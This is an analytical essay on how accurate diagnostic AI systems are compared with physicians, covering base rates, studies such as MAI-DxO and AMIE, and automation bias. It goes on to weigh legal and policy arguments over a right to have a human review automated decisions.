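Suppose 1,000 people use a diagnosis app and 20 of them have the illness it looks for. The app's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App raises an alarm | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| App reassures the user | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The app is wrong about 100 of the 1,000 people, or 10%. An app that told everyone they were healthy would be wrong only about the 20 who are ill, or 2%, so overall accuracy is a poor guide when few users are ill.

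Most of the alarms are false (98 of 116, or 84%) because healthy users far outnumber sick ones. If everyone who got an alarm appealed and the reviewers made no mistakes, the overturn rate would be 84%. That is slightly higher than the 80.7% in Medicare Advantage, even though this app classifies nine in ten healthy people correctly.

The app shows the same message to the two ill people it reassured and the 882 healthy ones. The message is right for 441 of every 442 people who receive it, so recipients can reasonably believe it, and the two ill people cannot tell from the screen that they should appeal.

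A few users will doubt a clear result anyway. Suppose 5% of the healthy people with a clear result ask for a human, and ill people with the same result are three times as likely to ask because their symptoms bother them more. The reviewers would receive about 44 appeals and find, on average, 0.3 missed illnesses. They would read nearly 150 files for each illness they found, and most of the missed illnesses would never reach them.

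The deployer has other ways to find these people. A clinician could sign off on all 884 clear results, but that is expensive. Alternatively, the developer could lower the threshold. If that raised sensitivity to 95% and cut specificity to 80%, the app would miss one ill person instead of two, but false alarms would double to 196.

The easiest change is to the message. Instead of calling the woman's mole harmless, the app could tell her that it found no sign of cancer in this photograph, and that she should see a doctor if the mole grows, bleeds or changes colour. Doctors routinely give such advice when they send a patient home. It works for illnesses that develop slowly enough, but someone with bleeding in the brain may not have time to come back.

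### Finding out who was really ill

All these measures require knowing the true diagnosis. For a mole, that comes from a biopsy, but doctors seldom cut out moles that look harmless. If only the 116 users who got an alarm in the example had further tests, doctors would find 18 illnesses, all of which the app had flagged, and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. To find the two illnesses the app missed, researchers have to follow up the people it cleared, or a random sample of them, much as the inspector general's reviewers did with insurers' denials.

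Studies of hospital software usually treat the diagnosis in the patient's record as correct. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* compares the diagnoses of an AI agent called MIRA with the discharge diagnoses of 574 patients who had one of eight diseases. MIRA agreed with the record in 88.9% of cases, ranging from 72.4% for pneumonia to 98.6% for appendicitis. Some of this variation may come from the records rather than the software, because a surgeon can see an inflamed appendix, while doctors often diagnose pneumonia from several uncertain signs. The paper warns that comparison with a single recorded diagnosis can misrepresent a system's performance, because the record may omit some of what the doctors knew.

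Doctors can recheck cases where the AI's diagnosis differs from the patient's record. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making*, physicians reviewed 181 cases and judged that in 4.4% of them the AI's diagnosis was valid although it differed from the record. Those cases would otherwise have counted as errors. It is harder to detect when a wrong diagnosis has been counted as correct because the original doctors misdiagnosed the patient and their notes led the AI to the same conclusion.

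### Microsoft's MAI-DxO study

The most widely reported comparison of AI with doctors appeared in *Science* on October 22, 2026, and Microsoft announced it the same day in Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft's system, MAI-DxO, is software that runs on top of an existing language model. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how the software makes the model play a panel of five doctors. One ranks the likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost, and one checks the others' work.

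In each case, the system starts with a few sentences about the patient. It can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only what the system asks for. If the file doesn't contain a test result, the gatekeeper invents one that fits the case. A third model grades the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 counts as correct because the patient's treatment would be largely the same. When doctors graded 112 diagnoses in the earlier version, they disagreed with the automated judge on five, and in four of those they thought it was too strict.

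The Science study used 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, which chooses them because they are difficult and instructive, and 325 cases from the records of emergency department patients. MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of the hard cases, compared with 36% for physicians, and 80% of the emergency cases, compared with 47% for physicians.

The physicians were generalists who worked alone. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues barred their 21 participants from looking anything up, partly because the published answers were online. The physicians got 20% of the cases right, spending an average of 12 minutes on each. Critics could fairly say that no doctor works like that. For the Science study, Microsoft let physicians use textbooks and online references, which raised their score on the hard cases from 22% to 36%, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System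 Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). That closed less than a quarter of the gap between the physicians and the system. Neither version compared the system with specialists or hospital teams, who would normally take over cases this hard.

Most of the Microsoft system's accuracy comes from the underlying model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with a short, simple prompt. Inc. Russia gives results for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

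| | Hard cases | Emergency cases |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians with references | 36% | 47% |
| MAI-DxO, main result | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 with a simple prompt | 72% | about 85% |
| GPT-5.5 with MAI-DxO | almost 87% | about 85% |

On the emergency cases, a publicly available model did as well without Microsoft's software as with it. A hospital or app company doesn't need a specially built system to diagnose written cases more accurately than a generalist working alone.

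Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often MAI-DxO raises false alarms, because none of the hard cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint. The emergency cases have the same gap. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), they come only from patients who were admitted to hospital and had an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so they don't represent everyone who walks into an emergency department. A system that flagged serious disease in everybody would lose few points on such cases, but it would do badly among the app's 1,000 users, 980 of whom are healthy. There is some evidence that MAI-DxO doesn't simply test for everything, since Microsoft estimates that its tests would have cost between a third and a half as much as those the physicians ordered (IBTimes UK, *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better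 at Diagnosing*).

The reference diagnoses in the emergency records can also be wrong. Clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the diagnosis in 13 (18%), Libnanews reports. If the remaining records were equally unreliable, even a perfect diagnostician would score only about 82%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, so either the other records are more reliable or the model tends to make the same mistakes as the doctors who wrote them. Either way, some of the 20% of MAI-DxO's diagnoses counted as errors are probably correct. Some of the physicians' "errors" probably are too, but faulty records can't explain a gap of 33 percentage points.

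### Chatbots in the hands of the public

In Microsoft's study, the software got clear answers to its questions. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested what happens when the information has to come from an ordinary person. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom written scenarios about someone feeling ill at home. Each participant had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

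The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups used chatbots based on 2024 models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenario directly. In conversations with participants, the share fell to between 66% and 73%, depending on the model. The participants themselves named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers. The control group did significantly better, with 1.76 times the odds of naming one, but still failed more than half the time.

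Information was lost both when users described their symptoms and when they chose among the chatbots' suggestions. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out important facts. Only seven of those users supplied more symptoms later. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. The conditions that users chose to list were correct 39% of the time, so users were hardly better than the chatbots at separating good suggestions from bad ones. This is a serious problem for a right to appeal, since someone who can't recognise a bad suggestion won't know when to object to it.

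Two users gave a chatbot very similar descriptions of the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second user could not have known that slightly different wording would have produced the right advice.

On their own, the chatbots were much worse at choosing a course of action than at naming illnesses, and chose correctly in 56.3% of cases. Participants using a chatbot chose correctly in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. All four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

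An independent test of a newer product also found under-triage, although newer models have more medical knowledge and may be better at prompting users for missing symptoms. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai tested ChatGPT Health, the consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. They wrote 60 medical scenarios in 16 versions each, which produced 960 responses. In some versions, for example, a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health recognised textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it recommended too little care in 52% of all emergency cases. For some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going straight to hospital.

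The Mount Sinai researchers wrote the messages themselves, so their result doesn't include the mistakes that real users make. It also reflects a deliberately difficult mix of cases rather than the questions people typically ask. The 52% rate applies to emergencies, which are a small share of the cases a health chatbot receives.

### From simulated cases to patients

Microsoft's gatekeeper replaced volunteers with simulated patients, which a language model can play by the thousand with little effort. Bean and colleagues also tried this, repeating their experiment with language models in the role of the participants. The chatbots did better than they had with people, and the simulated results varied less. The simulated results correlated only weakly with the human ones, so they were little help in predicting which scenarios would go wrong. Multiple-choice exam questions were little help either.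 In several cases, a chatbot scored above 80% on questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

Microsoft's gatekeeper makes diagnosis easier than in a real consultation in some ways. Its answers are in clinical language and free of the errors that arise when patients misremember or hide how much they drink. A doctor has also already examined the patient and decided what was worth recording. But the physicians in the study lost some of their usual advantages, such as seeing how ill a patient looks. The simulation could therefore be unfair to either the AI or the physicians, and the size of the gap between them in practice remains uncertain.

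Researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston ran a more realistic test, using the records of actual emergency patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes how they graded OpenAI's o1 model, from 2024, on 76 cases at three moments between the patient's arrival and admission to the hospital. At triage, when the least information was available, the model gave the exact diagnosis or one very close to it in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for a doctor. This advantage is much smaller than in Microsoft's study, which may be partly due to the older model as well as the cases. The model worked only from the text of the records, and its diagnoses did not affect anyone's care.

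The best evidence from live conversations concerns AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot. Inc. Russia reports that Google and Beth Israel published a study in The Lancet in October 2026 in which AMIE dealt with real urgent care patients while doctors watched live. In a version the researchers posted in March, 100 patients chatted with AMIE before seeing a doctor, and the supervising doctors never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons. The eventual diagnosis was on AMIE's list of possibilities in 90% of cases and among its first three in 75%.

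That is a good result for a system that talks to real patients, and it suggests that the failures Bean and colleagues found with general chatbots can be avoided. But every patient saw a doctor afterwards, so the study didn't test what happens when someone relies on the software alone. A hundred patients are also too few to estimate how often it misses rare emergencies. If an error occurs on average once in 200 conversations, a study of 100 patients has a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of containing none.

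Microsoft plans its own study at Beth Israel. Patients who consent will use MAI-DxO alongside their normal care, and researchers will compare its conclusions with the doctors'. The company didn't give a start date when it announced the plan.

### How often doctors are wrong

Diagnostic errors are less common in ordinary medicine, where most complaints are simple, than in the hard cases, of which Microsoft's physicians got 64% wrong. Singh, Meyer and Thomas estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults who use outpatient care, or roughly 12 million people, experience a diagnostic error each year. They thought about half of these errors could cause harm. A 2022 review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality put the rate in emergency departments at 5.7% of visits. Emergency physicians' organisations objected to that figure, with some reason, because it rested on three small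 studies from Canada, Spain and Switzerland.

The rate is much higher among patients who do badly. Auerbach and colleagues (2024) reviewed the records of 2,428 patients at 29 American hospitals who had died or been moved to intensive care after admission, and found a missed or delayed diagnosis in 23% of cases. Doctors, too, falsely reassure patients, and may never learn of the mistake if the patient goes elsewhere.

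These percentages can't be compared directly with the 20% of emergency cases that MAI-DxO got wrong. The doctors' 5.7% covers everyone who came to an emergency department, including people with sprained ankles, while MAI-DxO's cases were all serious enough for admission. Every wrong answer in a simulation also counts as an error, but reviewers of medical records usually count an error only if the doctor missed an opportunity to make the right diagnosis, which excludes illnesses that nobody could have recognised at the time.

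A fair comparison would have doctors and models assess the same patients, including healthy ones, and check weeks later which had been right. On the evidence so far, a strong model with a complete file probably makes fewer mistakes than a generalist working alone. No study has shown the same when a worried person types their symptoms into a phone. That person may have no doctor to consult, so a chatbot that is wrong more often than a doctor could still be better than no advice. But in the experiment by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did no better than a search engine.

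### Errors that fall unevenly

A diagnostic tool can perform well on average but poorly for a minority. Suppose a skin app detects 94% of cancers on light skin and 54% on dark skin, and one in ten users with cancer has dark skin. Its overall sensitivity is 90% (0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54%), the same as in the earlier example, but it falsely reassures nearly half of the users with cancer who have dark skin.

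Daneshjou and colleagues (2022), in *Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set*, tested three skin algorithms on photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses. One detected 69% of malignant conditions on the lightest skin and 23% on the darkest. Training on more varied photographs closed the gap, so the cause was largely the training data rather than a limit of the technology. In a 2021 study of chest X-rays, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that algorithms wrongly reported no disease more often in women, Black patients, young people and those on Medicaid.

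Both studies tested image classifiers that are now several years old. There is less evidence on language models. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of a patient's race or sex on ChatGPT Health's triage, but their study was too small to rule out a medically important difference. It also kept the description of symptoms the same when race or sex changed. People who write in a second language or leave out more detail may get worse answers even if the software responds to the same message in the same way for everyone.

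In a study by Groh and colleagues (2024), dermatologists and primary care doctors who diagnosed skin diseases from photographs without AI were also less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, by about four percentage points. A dermatologist who reviews the app's photograph of a mole on dark skin may therefore miss a cancer that the app missed.

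## Whether a human reviewer corrects errors or adds them

Human review improves decisions only if the reviewer is right about the appealed cases more often than the system was. A reviewer who misses the same cancer as a skin-cancer app leaves the patient no better off, and one who overrules a correct result makes things worse.

### The condition in numbers

Suppose a system correctly diagnoses 900 of 1,000 patients, and a reviewer is right in 70% of appealed cases. In the left column of the table, half of the misdiagnosed patients appeal, and so do 5% of the correctly diagnosed patients. In the right column, 10% of each group appeals.

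| | Wrongly diagnosed people appeal more often | Both groups appeal equally often |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals | 95 | 100 |
| System was right | 45 | 90 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 35 of 50 | 7 of 10 |
| Right answers the reviewer spoils | 13.5 of 45 | 27 of 90 |
| Right after review | 66.5 | 70 |
| Right among all 1,000 cases | 921.5 | 880 |

The same reviewer adds more than 20 right answers in one version and removes 20 in the other. With a system this accurate, wrongly diagnosed people would have to be nearly four times as likely to appeal as correctly diagnosed people for this reviewer to do more good than harm.

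The overturn rate wouldn't show that the reviewer is adding errors. The reviewer reverses 51% of appealed decisions on the left and 34% on the right, but 27 of every 34 reversals on the right are mistakes. A company that published the 34% figure might seem to be correcting many errors.

The calculation assumes that reversing a wrong answer always produces the right one, that the reviewer is as accurate on the system's errors as on its successes, and that all mistakes do equal harm. In diagnosis, the reviewer may replace one wrong disease with another, so the true number of corrections would be lower. But a cautious reviewer who reverses answers only on strong grounds could do better than the results in the table. Such a reviewer might correct 40% of the errors and wrongly reverse 2% of the right answers. That would leave about 64 right answers on the left, slightly fewer than before, but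 92 on the right, where the bolder reviewer lowered the total.

A review that lowers accuracy can still be justified if one kind of error does more harm than the other. In the earlier example of an app with 1,000 users, about 44 healthy people and an average of 0.3 ill people appealed against a clear result. A reviewer who was right 70% of the time would needlessly alarm about 13 of the healthy people and find an average of 0.2 missed illnesses. That is roughly 60 false alarms for each illness found, which might be worthwhile if the alarm led to a small biopsy and the illness was melanoma.

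New evidence changes the result more than a better reviewer does. If examining the patient or ordering a test raises the reviewer's accuracy to 95%, then after review 90 of the 95 answers on the left and 95 of the 100 on the right are correct. Review then helps even when wrongly diagnosed people are no more likely to appeal than anyone else. Without new evidence, the reviewer has to be better than the system at reading the same file.

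Which column real appeals resemble depends on what the person knows. The coat customer knows whether she received a parcel, so honest appeals about missing parcels probably belong on the left. Bean and colleagues found that patients often can't tell a good suggestion from a bad one, so appeals against a diagnosis fall closer to the right. In Medicare Advantage, the gap between the overturn rate and the sampled error rate suggests that appealed decisions are much more likely to be wrong than decisions in general, although missing paperwork explains some of the gap.

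### People and AI working together

A reviewer who sees the system's answer before deciding is working with AI, and hundreds of experiments have tested how well people do that. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results, mostly on AI that predates today's language models. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit that makes scores from different tests comparable. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than whichever of the two performed better alone. The combination improved on the better performer when that was the human and did worse when it was the AI.

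Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (2026), using AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (by 0.53) and worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (by 0.35). Only 171 results allow the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone, and results varied widely between experiments. The researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Even so, the two analyses reached similar results from largely separate bodies of research.

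This finding implies that a person who reviews the output of a stronger system will often make it worse. But the participants usually handled ordinary cases rather than contested ones, and no affected person brought them an objection or a new document. The finding therefore applies more directly to human sign-off than to appeals.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to separating the value of a second look from the value of new evidence. The researchers hired 227 professional radiologists to judge chest X-rays with the image alone, with the AI's estimated probability of disease, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI did not have the clinical history, which included the treating doctor's reason for ordering the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared every judgment with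 the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its estimates did not improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. The radiologists' estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Seeing the AI's estimates improved their accuracy when it predicted with high confidence that a patient had no disease, and reduced their accuracy when its prediction was uncertain.

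Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's estimate too little weight, which is the opposite of automation bias. They also treated it as independent evidence, although it was based on the same image they had examined. A radiologist who notices a faint shadow, and then sees that the AI rates disease as likely, may count the shadow twice. The researchers calculated that it would be best to give most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate. If the radiologists had combined the estimate with their own judgment correctly, it would have been best to show it to them in many more cases.

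The experiment is a limited guide to 2026 because its algorithm dates from 2019 and participants who were right when the five experts were wrong were counted as mistaken. But the explanation concerns how people reason, so it would still apply with a better algorithm. The experiment gives some support for having reviewers record their own view before they see the system's answer, and more support for giving them facts the system lacked.

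*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar pattern among physicians using a chatbot in a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues. The researchers randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 with their usual references or the references alone, and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the chatbot and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Physicians with access to it therefore missed most of its potential benefit, either because they rejected good suggestions or because they asked for them badly.

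GPT-4 is obsolete, and later trials have found better results when physicians work with AI. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* summarizes a later trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved how physicians managed patients, and points to larger gains where physicians had training in AI or a workflow built for collaboration. But stronger models are also harder for reviewers to correct. When software diagnoses written cases much better than a generalist, as Microsoft's MAI-DxO did, a generalist who rereads the same file is unlikely to improve on its diagnosis.

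### Deference to wrong answers

The table is based on the assumption that reviewers are as accurate on the system's errors as on its successes. Automation bias makes them less accurate on the errors, which are the cases an appeal is supposed to correct. The clearest demonstration is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, reported in *Augmentation or erosion?*, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

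When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. If those rates applied to the left column of the table, inexperienced reviewers would get about 46 of 95 answers right, barely more than the 45 the system got right without them, and very experienced reviewers would get about 60. However, when Yu and colleagues, including Agarwal, reanalysed the data from the X-ray experiment in 2024, they found that experience did not help predict who benefits from AI, so seniority alone is an uncertain basis for choosing reviewers.

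Physicians trained to evaluate AI output critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, tested 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course that included such training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions, which about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the suggestions for three cases. Those physicians scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, and the statistically adjusted gap was 14 points. If the whole effect came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

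The evidence is mixed on whether explanations help reviewers catch an AI system's errors. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people gained more from AI when it explained its answers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Both findings can be true if explanations mainly make people more willing to follow the system. That helps when the system is right, but a reviewer on appeal mostly needs help with the cases where it is wrong.

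Experiments with planted errors may also overstate how much doctors defer to AI in clinics. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a chatbot assessed real patients before they saw a specialist. The researchers tried to tell from the specialists' notes which patients had used the chatbot and did hardly better than chance, so they concluded that the specialists hadn't simply adopted its assessments. The test would have missed a few serious errors that doctors copied, but it is some evidence against wholesale deference.

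Participants in these experiments were not told that anyone had contested the AI's answer. An objection alerts the reviewer to a possible error, and a good one also shows where to look. Objections may reduce automation bias considerably, but this has not been tested. If a woman writes that her mole has doubled in size since March, rather than only that she is worried, the dermatologist has a reason to distrust the app's "harmless" rating.

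### Whether reviewers keep their skill

A reviewer also has to be able to do the work without the system. In August 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* which suggested that this ability can decline within months. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that highlights possible polyps on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 highly experienced doctors performed without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after.

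The researchers thought the doctors had come to depend on the highlighting and searched less attentively without it. Critics pointed out that the comparison was not randomized. The total number of colonoscopies at the centres rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so tired or hurried doctors could have missed more. The patients may also have differed, since someone chose which of them would be examined with AI.

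Another figure in the study supports the critics. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also lower than the rate before its introduction. Randomized trials have generally found that this kind of AI raises detection, so something besides lost skill had probably changed, such as the mix of patients or the workload. The study is a good reason to run a proper trial, but it doesn't establish that AI erodes skill or how fast.

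The clinicians who use a diagnosis tool every day are the most obviously qualified to review appeals against its results, but they would also be the first to lose the habit of working without it. A deployer could detect a decline in reviewers' accuracy, whatever the cause, by regularly having them assess cases without the tool and comparing their answers with later test results.

### Huq's case against the right

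In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, uses doubts like these to argue against having the right at all. He considers American government decisions on matters such as bail and welfare. People already choose the data and goals for the software used in these decisions, he argues, so a right to a human adds something distinct only if a person reviews the case after the software has classified someone. He then asks whether such reviews would reduce errors overall.

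Huq discusses an example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas, was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her, and one conscientious official uncovered the mistake. Huq replies that a rule has to be judged by all the cases it produces. For every Catherine Taylor, there may be an "Elizabeth Taylor" who persuades a human to grant a claim the system had correctly refused. He expects wealth, class and knowledge to be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the claim.

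His evidence that people make decisions worse comes from criminal justice. Several studies found that predictions of whether someone would reoffend became less accurate when probation officers overrode the statistical estimate. After the Supreme Court allowed federal judges to depart from sentencing guidelines in 2005, differences between judges' sentences increased sharply, and some studies found that racial disparities did too.

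Huq adds that under many rules only a fixed set of facts counts, so a person's other reasons can't change the result. If the system lacks an important fact, he would improve the system for everyone, because correcting one case at a time leaves the fault in place and may delay its repair. He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", enforceable in court and supported by testing and audits.

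In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese of the University of Pennsylvania supports Huq and suggests that people may one day demand machine decisions. He cites eBay's fully automated tool for disputes between buyers and sellers, whose users are apparently more likely to return than customers who never had a dispute. This is evidence of satisfaction rather than accuracy, but it weakens the assumption that people always want a human. Huq also argues that a machine's decision can do less harm to a person's dignity than an official hurriedly picking over their failings. People who prefer a machine's decision lose nothing from a right to appeal, since they don't have to use it.

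The override studies are weaker evidence against appeals than against discretion. The probation officers had mostly the same kind of information as the software and decided for themselves when to override it. In an appeal, the affected person starts the process and can supply a document that the system never had. The sentencing example has a further weakness, which Huq partly concedes. Judges who disagree about how severely to punish are not necessarily making errors, and no objective test can show whether a sentence is just.

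His point about fixed rules is also weaker than it seems, because a fixed rule still has to be applied to true facts. Even if the shop allows a refund only when the coat never arrived, so that the customer's other reasons don't count, the dispute is about whether the courier's record is true. Catherine Taylor's case was also a dispute about whether a record was true.

Huq has a stronger argument for repairing the system, but this doesn't require giving up appeals. Kaminski and Urban, who argue for a right to contest AI, want it in addition to systemic regulation. As Huq acknowledges, appeals help to find the faults that audits then measure. They also help the person who needs housing this month, when the improved system may be a year away. His remaining objection is stronger when wrongly granting an appeal could do more harm. A mistaken $60 refund does little harm, while a mistaken release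 on bail may lead to a violent crime.

Adam-Prassl's *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026), a more recent criticism of the right, reaches a different conclusion from Huq's. It judges that the version in Article 22 of the GDPR "has failed on all counts", from accuracy to dignity, and proposes involving people before, after and above the automated decision. Its remedies include better ways to contest the decision.

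### Green's criticism of oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan disputes the assumption that adding a person makes a system safe. He compared 41 policies that call for human oversight with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people generally can't do what the policies require. They fail to notice the algorithm's errors, and when they override the algorithm, they often do so wrongly or in a biased way.

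Green concludes that oversight rules can do harm even when everyone obeys them. They make a faulty algorithm look acceptable because a human is there to catch its mistakes, and they let the agency blame that human when a mistake gets through. He also thinks review after the fact is a weak safeguard. Working conditions make reviewing harder. Hindi (2025) quotes him as saying that the people who review online platforms' automated decisions are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to get through.

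Green would shift the burden to the institution. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, and the public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan. That evidence isn't hard to collect for an appeal route. A deployer could add cases with known answers to reviewers' queues, some that the system got right and some that it got wrong, and count how many errors the reviewers correct and how many right answers they overturn. The table above requires only those two numbers and an estimate of who appeals.

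Green cites an exception to his own pessimistic view. In 2020, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied staff at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania who used a score to help decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault had made the software show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had other information about the family, including what the caller had said, so this fits Agarwal's finding that patient history helped radiologists.

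An appeal reviewer also has an easier task than the overseers in the policies Green criticizes. A clinician who signs off on 884 clear results has to notice the two wrong ones unaided, but an appeal reviewer receives a case that someone has already picked out. Green's warning about false comfort still applies, because a company that cites its appeal route as proof that its software is safe is relying on its customers to find the errors.

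### Lobel's automation rights

Lobel thinks the greater danger is keeping people involved where machines do better. She proposes that people could demand AI that outperforms humans, and that institutions would have a duty to use it. She complains that legislators judge AI by its absolute failures and never ask how often people fail. She would compare humans and AI on performance, access, opacity, how easily failures can be traced, prospects for improvement, and liability.

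Lobel's examples come largely from transport. In crowded airspace, aircraft may fly as close as 1,000 feet apart vertically if they have sufficiently accurate instruments and use the autopilot. California's governor twice vetoed bills that would have required a human safety operator in self-driving trucks, and Lobel agrees with the vetoes partly because a human override could make the trucks less safe. By the same reasoning, a tired doctor would not be allowed to overrule a better diagnosis tool.

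Lobel makes the right comparison, but mostly for all cases together. A tool can outperform doctors overall and still do worse on the cases that patients contest, as the left column of the table illustrates. The autopilot is also a poor model for removing people, since airlines keep two pilots in the cockpit for when it fails. Another of her examples is a study of child welfare software that made caseworkers better at their jobs, which is a success for people and software together.

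In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue that machines are not necessarily an improvement just because people decide badly. They say decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that are particularly difficult to leave to an algorithm. This argument is persuasive for the work of a judge or social worker, or of a doctor helping a dying patient choose between treatments. It is much less persuasive for judging whether a mole is malignant, where the patient mainly wants the right answer.

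Her proposal and the right to appeal to a human can coexist if the law doesn't prohibit human intervention altogether. A patient might have the right both to have AI check a doctor's diagnosis and to have a doctor check the AI's. Both rights are valuable because a second judgment can catch errors in the first.

### Who else could hear the appeal

If the aim is a second judgment, a second AI system could replace the single human reviewer and would be the cheapest option. Suppose it is also right in 90% of all cases. If its errors are independent of the first system's, it gets about 86 of the 95 appeals in the left column right, compared with the human's 67. If it repeats half of the first system's errors but is still right 90% of the time overall, it gets only about 68 right. In the right column, the second system makes no difference on average, whether or not it shares errors with the first,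 because both are right equally often.

Different language models often make the same errors. Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models tended to share more errors, even when different companies had built them. A deployer that wants an AI to hear appeals should therefore choose one that errs on different cases than the original system does, and not just the one with the highest score. To find out whether it does, the deployer must test both systems on the same cases, with known answers.

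Nevada has planned to use AI within its appeal body. According to AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025), the software would read hearing transcripts and evidence in disputes over unemployment benefits and draft a ruling, which was expected to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would sign or revise the draft, and the department would investigate whenever the referee disagreed with it. These investigations may improve the software, but they also discourage disagreement, which takes the referee extra time and attracts scrutiny that signing does not. Five minutes is also too short to read a contested file. Colorado's August draft would have ruled out this arrangement in the areas its act covers.

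A panel is slower than a single reviewer but can be more accurate. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right 78% of the time. That would raise the number of right answers in the left column from 67 to about 74. In the right column, the system was right in 90% of appeals, and matching it would take nine such reviewers. Real reviewers share training and read the same file, so their mistakes are not fully independent and the gain is smaller. Deployers can preserve some of the gain by having members record their votes before they discuss the case or see the system's answer.

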